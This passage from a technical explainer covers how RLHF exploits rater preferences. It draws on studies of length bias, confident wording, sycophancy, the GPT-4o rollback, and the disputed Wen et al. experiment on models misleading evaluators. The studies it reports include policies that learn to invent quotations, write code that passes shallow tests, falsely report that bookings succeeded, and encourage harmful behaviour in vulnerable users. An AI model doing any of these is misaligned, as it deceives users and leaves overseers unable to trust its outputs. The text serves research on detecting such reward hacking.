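Setting the length term to zero gives the expected win rate for summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the policies' win rate against the human summaries fell by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger policy. Arena's "style control" similarly adds response features to the Bradley-Terry model.

To test how far they could optimize against their reward model, the researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, varying the KL penalty. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones, and the researchers compared the resulting win rates with those the reward model predicted. Actual preference rose with light optimization but fell with more, while predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers'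 choices.

Gao and colleagues later traced the same rise and fall in detail with a gold model, but here people judged the summaries. At a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final policies, the summaries had turned into strings of stock phrases. Several described someone who "stubbornly postponees" something, and many ended with "pls halp". They still conveyed the gist of the post, but a careful reader could easily see that they were badly written.

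Stiennon and colleagues made a similar comparison with ROUGE, a standard automatic metric that scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 draws, selecting for ROUGE in some runs and for a reward model's score in others. Human preference peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, when they selected for ROUGE. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time on those from the RLHF policy, which is no better than chance. The larger reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on the RLHF policy's summaries.

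### Work without an answer key

Human preference is most useful where nobody can write an answer key, as in legal drafting. A strong brief can lose because of bad facts, so even the outcome of a case is a poor guide to the brief's quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave practicing attorneys 30 realistic legal tasks, each with responses at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys compared pairs of responses and also scored each response against a detailed list of criteria.

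The pairwise choices matched the intended order 67% of the time, against 54% for the scores, and took less than half as long. Individual choices were noisy, but combining them for each task gave an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the scores. The researchers created that order by prompting one model in different ways, so it is not an independent ground truth, though an attorney with more than 30 years of experience found the differences realistic.

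Expert votes of this kind are expensive. Yang and colleagues put the value of the attorneys' time, for both methods together, at about $48,500.

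## How training exploits what raters like

A rater who votes within a few minutes can't check everything in a response, so the vote depends partly on features visible at a glance. Long answers look thorough, confident answers look well informed, and answers that agree with the user feel helpful. A language model can easily add any of these features, whether or not the answer is right.

The reward model learns which features raters like, and training makes those features more common. Fresh raters also score them highly, so the held-out preference score doesn't reveal that training is exploiting what raters like.

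Even a weak preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose a flattering opening raises a response's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 56% without improving its quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, that advantage is worth log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points of reward. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward multiplies the odds of a flattering opening by e^(0.24/β), where β is the penalty weight. If 10% of the starting model's responses open with flattery, about 55% do after training with β = 0.1, and about 93% with β = 0.05.

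| Penalty weight β | Responses that open with flattery | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 52.7% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 55.0% |

The votes show an improvement although the responses are no better.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preference data, sorted the responses from before and after training into 20-token length bands, and compared the average rewards within each band. Gains within a band reflect something other than length, and the rest of the gain comes from the shift toward longer responses.

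They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

This reward is highest when a response reaches the target length L. The win rates below are against the starting model.

| Data | Source of preferences | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length formula |
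|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | Automatically generated | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. However, these win rates come from language models that simulate raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may also be biased toward longer responses.

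Length doesn't fully explain the win rates either. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those responses were longer than those from the policies trained for length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept these policies from padding their answers with repetition, so they learned to be more descriptive instead.

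They traced the problem mainly to the reward models. The preference data favored longer responses only slightly, but the reward scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer responses had no advantage, the correlation disappeared. But the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, so it had apparently learned little besides length from those comparisons.

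*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the same weakness. One reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version made wrong by changing one word. Adding an empty remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66. The full test includes right and wrong answers in concise, detailed and formatted styles. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, even a leading reward model picked the right one only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance.

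Experts may also favor longer responses. In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, the response intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the attorneys' votes could not show whether they were rewarding quality or length.

To find out, the researchers asked 12 of the attorneys to judge 300 pairs again. They kept the best response in each pair and regenerated the weaker one, so that it was now longer by about as many words as it had been shorter. The attorneys' preference for the best response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Let L be the contribution of length and Q the contribution of everything else:

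0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage above chance. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval about 44% to 94%) and assumes the reversal changed only the effect of length.

That assumption may well be wrong, because the longer version of a weak memo can contain more useful law, so Yang and colleagues don't treat the 66% as pure bias. The result still weakens their evidence that attorneys' pairwise votes track quality. According to the model, the attorneys would prefer the best response only 57% of the time if the effect of length were balanced out.

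### Confident wording

A confident tone is more troublesome than length because it can change what raters believe about the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) began by examining how different errors affect overall quality scores. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 responses, and another rated the same responses from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

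In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either complex or simple language. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the quality of 1,500 responses, marked errors in them and judged how assertive they were. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves for comparison.

Crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they probably contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

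Complex language was less misleading than confident language. It did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, and the researchers found fewer errors in the complex responses, so a reader who took complexity as a sign of accuracy would have been partly right in this sample.

Quality ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings, since good answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but the models also differed in many other ways. Wen and colleagues tested more directly whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

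### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

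To see whether human feedback contributes to this, Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the rater's choice, holding the others constant.

Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won, though not always the best. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, the size of the bias in the flattery example above.

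The researchers then tested whether crowdworkers prefer truth or agreement when the two conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote responses that either corrected the user or convincingly agreed. Crowdworkers usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. They had no stake in the beliefs and could not look anything up.

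The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the same weakness. It scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time and, on the hardest misconceptions, above an explained correction 45% of the time. The researchers deliberately made the test severe by choosing each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 drafts according to another reward model.

Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise texts that users liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made a different model less likely to repeat mistakes or accept wrong answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences are probably only one of its causes.

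Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) dispute the broader claim that raters reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. The grader matched human judgments of inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time.

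They then calculated how often the more agreeable response won, minus how often the less agreeable one won. The table gives this gap in percentage points for three sets of human preferences.

| Claims in the user's message | Anthropic's preference data | Arena votes | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

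In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, showed almost no overall preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

The Arena votes are an awkward exception because many developers use them as a held-out measure. Voters favored agreement most strongly when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The votes don't isolate the effect of agreement, since the two responses usually came from different models that could differ in other ways. But even a weak preference can matter after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model may learn to favor agreement in general from examples in which the user was mostly right.

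Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model using an AI judge whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than that of a model whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

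### Warmth without raters

Training a model to sound warm can lower its accuracy, even without raters or a reward model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the assistant's side of real conversations in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten responses and tested them on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

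Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and about 12 points when the user expressed sadness. Warm responses were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase to 7.0 points.

As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than before, so training on new text alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. However, the warm and cold texts may have differed in more than warmth.

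On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those scores would have missed most of the damage. If raters favor warmth, RLHF could cause similar damage, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test that.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its response, but users reveal much more about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy can learn to exploit that information.

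In one study, researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users tended to rate it poorly when it mentioned the failure.

In a therapy-like setting, most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior, such as drug use. The policy learned to recognize those users from cues about their character and encourage the behavior with them, while continuing to behave appropriately with nearly everyone else.

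An average approval score is almost useless for detecting a change in how the policy treats only 2% of users. Approval can change by at most 2 percentage points, and here the change would look like an improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between this policy and the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior, though they improved the policy's scores on the standard tests. In the booking setting, the researchers instead used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking.

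The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward harmful responses, so it can't show how common such users are. But it shows that even rare users of this kind could shape the policy if the policy can recognize them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that real users had appeared to like. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

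The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolates the new reward's effect.

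Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's measures. Offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked the update.

Some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model before release, thought the new model's behavior was slightly off. Several were more concerned about changes in its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no internal testing explicitly identified. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the model because the numbers were favorable, despite the testers' vague doubts.

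The A/B tests took place after training, so in that sense they were held out. But they relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If those ratings favored agreeable answers, both the reward and the test scores would rise as the model became more agreeable.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Although the standard was clear, OpenAI did not test the update against it before release.

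In its first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- Problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a release even when A/B tests looked good.
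- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some releases would include an early trial with users who volunteer to give feedback.

More feedback from volunteers may help least with sycophancy, because volunteers could like an agreeable model as much as the A/B testers did. A sycophancy test can instead check whether the model agrees with a claim known to be false, whatever users think of the answer.

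### When a preference is not a mistake

Users may want longer or warmer answers, and a developer who treats every such preference as an error replaces the users' taste with the developer's own. Longer answers can also be more useful. A longer legal memo, for example, may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out. A pleasant tone may be part of what people want from an assistant, even when it adds no information.

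This reply is strongest when the rater can see everything that matters to the choice. Someone who enjoys a chatty answer is not wrong about anything. But Hosking's crowdworkers wrongly believed that assertive responses contained fewer errors, and many would presumably have changed their ratings after a fact check. A useful test of whether a preference is a mistake is therefore whether the rater would keep it when better informed.

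People can also sincerely prefer answers that lead to harm. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for their actions (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). A rating given right after an answer can't measure how that answer later affects the way someone treats other people.

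Training can turn a reasonable preference into a problem by extending it too far. For example, raters who prefer a 120-token answer to an 80-token one may not want 230 tokens. Fresh votes can reveal this if raters eventually find the answers too long, but not if they keep taking length as a sign of quality.

### Style control

Voting sites can adjust their ratings for style after people have voted. Arena's style control works like the length adjustment that Stiennon and colleagues made for summaries, but Liu and colleagues describe it as covering Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) as well as length. In simplified form, the regression is:

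log-odds that A beats B = a_A − a_B + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in formatting)

Here a_A and a_B are the models' adjusted strengths, and γ₁ and γ₂ measure how strongly style predicts votes. The regression can estimate γ₁ and γ₂ because the style of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is much longer than when the two answers are about the same length, the regression attributes the difference in win rate to length.

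Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, or log-odds of 0.41, and A's answers are typically twice as long. If doubling the length adds 0.30 to the log-odds across all votes, only 0.11 remains for A's other qualities. Adjusted for length, A's win rate is about 53%.

The adjustment doesn't establish that style caused the votes. If A's answers are longer because they explain more, the regression may subtract some of the value of the explanation along with the padding. The unadjusted rating errs the other way by giving full credit for padding that voters like. Comparing the two ratings at least shows how much a model's position depends on the measured features.

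Style control also needs examples in which style and quality vary independently. In the legal study, the longer response was almost always the one intended to be better, so no regression on the original votes could have reliably separated the effect of length from that of quality. Yang and colleagues therefore had to regenerate the weaker responses and ask the attorneys to vote again.

The adjustment covers only the features that someone has chosen to measure. Counting words or headings is easy, but detecting unjustified confidence requires knowing whether the answer is right, and detecting sycophancy requires knowing whether the user is right. A policy can therefore keep gaining votes through confidence or flattery after the site has adjusted for length and formatting. Penalizing one feature can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026)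 penalized length during training, and the answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate.

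## Does RLHF teach models to mislead evaluators? A disputed experiment

In Hosking's experiment, crowdworkers missed more errors in confident answers, but the researchers had told the models to sound confident. To test whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing without such an instruction, researchers must measure human approval and correctness on the same outputs, before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this with about 150 hours of human evaluation and published the results at ICLR 2025. Training raised approval but barely changed correctness, and evaluators accepted more wrong outputs than before. Another team later found faults in the training code that cast doubt on what caused these results.

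### Two tasks with known answers

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the right answer. The other option was the wrong answer that had drawn the most votes.

The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

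Wen and colleagues started from two 7-billion-parameter models that had learned to imitate good answers, and trained them with three different rewards:

- **Reading, task-specific reward:** a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of answers and the arguments for them.
- **Reading, general reward:** a reward model that had learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena.
- **Programming:** a point for passing the two easiest of the problem's unit tests, with no reward model.

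The programming reward, which uses two tests, imitates how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the two-test reward, 0.63 with one another, and only 0.49 with full correctness.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and none judged the same question twice.

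These evaluators had better reasons to be careful than most Arena visitors. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers had also dismissed applicants who simply agreed with the model during a practice round.

### Approval without correctness

Evaluators stated how confident they were that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The false positive rates below cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

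| Setup | Change in approval (points) | False positive rate | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but a developer who looked only at approval would have thought all three training runs had succeeded. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

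The samples were fairly small. On 200 of the 250 questions for each task, the policies were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, so each false positive rate is based on roughly 100 questions. Increases of 18 to 24 points are still too large to attribute to chance alone.

Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also didn't try less hard after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540).

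### How the wrong outputs persuaded

Both the starting policy and the trained one invented evidence, but the starting policy's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On one question about open-access publishing, the trained policy backed a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator accepted the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent. The starting policy sometimes began by defending answer A and finished by defending B, which revealed the error. After RLHF, arguments for wrong answers tended to defend one answer throughout, and their logical gaps were harder to spot.

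In programming, the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Some of the trained policy's wrong programs passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests. In one case, only the trained policy's program got through the evaluator's checks, although it passed just 26.8% of the official tests and the starting policy's program passed 58.3%.

The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on testing instead, the check that RLHF had trained the policy to pass. The programs contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

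Wen and colleagues tried to catch these errors automatically with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Such probes work almost perfectly on a model that researchers have deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the probe did little better than chance on the RLHF policy.

### Training on correctness itself

To see whether the flawed rewards were responsible, the researchers repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The reading policy earned a reward only for the right answer, and the programming policy only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the original questions.

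Correctness now improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the choice of reward affects how persuasive reinforcement learning makes a model's errors.

Human approval, however, rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and answered that they were unsure. Approval therefore did not reflect a real improvement here, although it had risen without one in the main experiment.

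### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the reading experiment with the general reward. They had planned to build on the experiment, and at first their results were similar to the original ones. The reward model's score rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

But a trained policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy that Wen's team had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. This odd behavior prompted an inspection of the code, which revealed two serious faults.

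The code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, so the policy saw only the opening. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened version.

The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. It could therefore score how plausible the argument sounded but couldn't check it against the text.

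The first fault alone almost guaranteed that correctness would stay flat. A policy that got every answerable question right and guessed on the rest would score only 56–57%, or slightly more if some answers were easy to guess.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. Llama 2 can't process texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but again left out part of the story.

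| Run | Story text | Accuracy before and after RLHF | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, Llama 2 | Opening for the policy, none for the reward model | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Corrected setup, Llama 3.1 | Full story for both | 49% → 72% | No |
| Llama 3.1 with the faults restored | Opening for the policy, none for the reward model | Stayed near chance | No |

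The corrected run reverses the original result. With the story available, the same kind of training mostly taught the policy to answer correctly.

The last row shows that the gaming didn't return when Chandna and colleagues restored the two faults. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have mattered too, although the paper's summary attributes the gaming entirely to the faults. The new prompts may have discouraged invented evidence, because they describe a checker that marks whether each quotation appears in the story.

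Chandna and colleagues reply that the original finding is fragile either way. If the effect disappears with a newer model, it may not generalize across models, and if it disappears after modest changes to the prompts, it may not occur in realistic training. That is a fair point, but their test for gaming is narrow. It requires accuracy to fall, whereas Wen's team was concerned with approval that rises while accuracy stays the same. The last run had no human ratings, so it can't rule that out.

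### Programming and the task-specific reward

The re-examination retrained a policy in only one of the three setups. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team had an academic budget. They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward, but its reward model also lacked the story, so the same objection very likely applies.

The programming result is harder to dismiss, although the experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit could encourage dense code, which might explain part of the loss in readability. But most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues did not expect these faults to account for most of the effect.

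The programming setup has a different weakness as evidence about RLHF, because its reward came from two unit tests, not from a model of human preferences. It shows what happens when training rewards a shallow check similar to the evaluators' own, but a learned reward model may or may not act like such a check.

### The original team's answer

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate. They described the experiment as a model organism, meaning a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. They had not prompted the policy to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long document, and they said many companies also have to truncate text because long inputs are expensive.

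This argument has some merit, because reading a 5,000-token passage takes around 15 minutes and an evaluator with three minutes can't check most of it. But an evaluator can still look up a quotation or search for a name, which a reward model without the story can't do. Wen's team also cited earlier experiments in which judges lacked the full text, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

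The reply also fits poorly with the paper, which presents the effect as arising under a standard RLHF pipeline. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but the main text doesn't explain the omission or mention that the stories given to the policy were truncated. Readers could easily take the result as a finding about ordinary training, when it came from training in which the right answer was usually out of reach.

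### What the human ratings still show

Faults in the training code don't invalidate the human ratings. Evaluators judged real outputs without knowing their source, and the researchers compared their ratings with independently established answers. Approval among these paid, fairly careful evaluators rose by 6 to 14 points without a matching gain in correctness, so a higher approval rate under time pressure can't establish that a model has become more accurate.

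The ratings are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF causes this. Developers normally try to give the policy the documents it needs, and the corrected run suggests that the policy may then learn mainly to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user ratings. Carroll also co-wrote the study by Williams and colleagues on training with feedback from simulated users.

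Nobody appears to have repeated the human evaluation with a policy from the corrected setup. It would be well worth doing, because a more accurate policy could still make more convincing errors. A policy that is right 72% of the time still makes mistakes, and the re-examination didn't test whether people would catch them.

A newer human study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), fixed the AI's accuracy at 50% and varied the explanations that people saw. The share of approved answers that were wrong was very high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when it gave points both for and against. The study didn't involve RLHF training, but it supports the idea that one-sided arguments make errors harder to catch.

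### Why missing information favors persuasion

A policy can raise its reward in the reading task by choosing the right answer more often or by arguing more persuasively. In simplified form:

expected reward = a × (chance that the answer is right) + b × (persuasiveness of the argument)

The weights a and b are how much the reward model effectively rewards correctness and persuasiveness. If the reward model isn't given the story, a is close to zero, because right and wrong answers with equally plausible arguments get the same score. If the policy isn't given the story, training can hardly raise its chance of being right, whatever the value of a. In either case, training can increase the reward mainly by making the policy more persuasive.

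Suppose a is 1 point and better arguments can add up to 0.2 points. Raising accuracy from 49% to 72% is then worth 0.23 points, slightly more than persuasion. With the shortened stories, accuracy can rise only from about 50% to 57%, which is worth 0.07 points. Persuasion is then worth almost three times as much as accuracy, even if the reward model identifies right answers perfectly.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a Llama 3 model as an assistant in a simulated shop. The user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the price. The assistant had a product description, which the researchers varied to confirm the feature, rule it out, or leave it uncertain. The table gives the share of responses in which the model claimed the product had the feature, before and after RLHF for user satisfaction.

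| What the description showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature is absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the policy lacked the information, the odds of an unfounded positive claim rose about 21-fold, which fits the explanation above. But the odds of a false claim also rose about 16-fold when the description plainly showed that the feature was absent. Giving the policy the facts is therefore not enough to prevent false claims if the rater can't check them.

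Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims had come to match those beliefs less closely. This suggests that these false claims didn't come from confusion. Meanwhile, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose above 80%.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a policy was rewarded only for shifting a listener's belief. In a test based on cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, it made about one fabricated claim per game at first and more than six after 100 training steps against a stubborn listener.

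Training can make models less misleading when the judge has more information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models that argued alone with models that argued against an opponent. As training went on, the debaters quoted more evidence from the text. An opponent's well-supported speech probably makes unsupported claims easier for the judge to notice.

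### When the information is there but the judge doesn't use it

Wen's reading setup left out the story, but a judge can also fail to check an answer when it has everything it needs to do so. Zhou tested this with school mathematics problems and AI judges in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). A 4-billion-parameter model answered each problem, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on the ones it accepted. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning at length.

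The judge's approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between approval and accuracy no longer widened. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so the policy had learned more than the quirks of one judge.

The judge saw the whole problem and could solve about 93% of such problems itself. Yet when Zhou told it to recompute the answer before deciding, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%. Seeing a plausible answer had apparently kept it from solving the problem itself, much as a persuasive argument may discourage a hurried evaluator from searching the passage.

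The policy's own accuracy limits how far approval can mislead. If a judge accepts everything, approval exceeds accuracy by exactly the share of wrong answers, so the gap can never be larger than

1 − accuracy

At 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. The same limit applies with human evaluators, where it is about 50 points for Wen's original reading policy and 28 for the corrected one. Giving the policy the full story therefore also left fewer errors that evaluators could mistake for correct answers.

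Even a weak judge doesn't always lead to this outcome. With a 12-billion-parameter model from another family, approval rose relative to accuracy in three of five training runs but not in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a developer who tried just one could easily have concluded there was no problem.

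## Task scores as the held-out truth and how they rise without ability

Wen's team and Zhou could see approval diverge from accuracy because every question in their experiments had a known answer. A task score also relies on known answers. It is the share of a set of problems that a model solves according to a fixed check, such as an answer key or unit tests. Developers often treat this score as the truth when they judge reward models and human votes, but it can also rise when ability doesn't.

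### How a response becomes a score

A benchmark, or standard test, needs a set of problems, a way to find the final answer in the model's text, and a verifier that decides whether the answer is right. In mathematics, developers typically prompt the model to put its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares the contents with the answer key. In programming, the verifier runs unit tests on the model's code. Where neither method works, developers can use another language model to compare the response with a reference answer.

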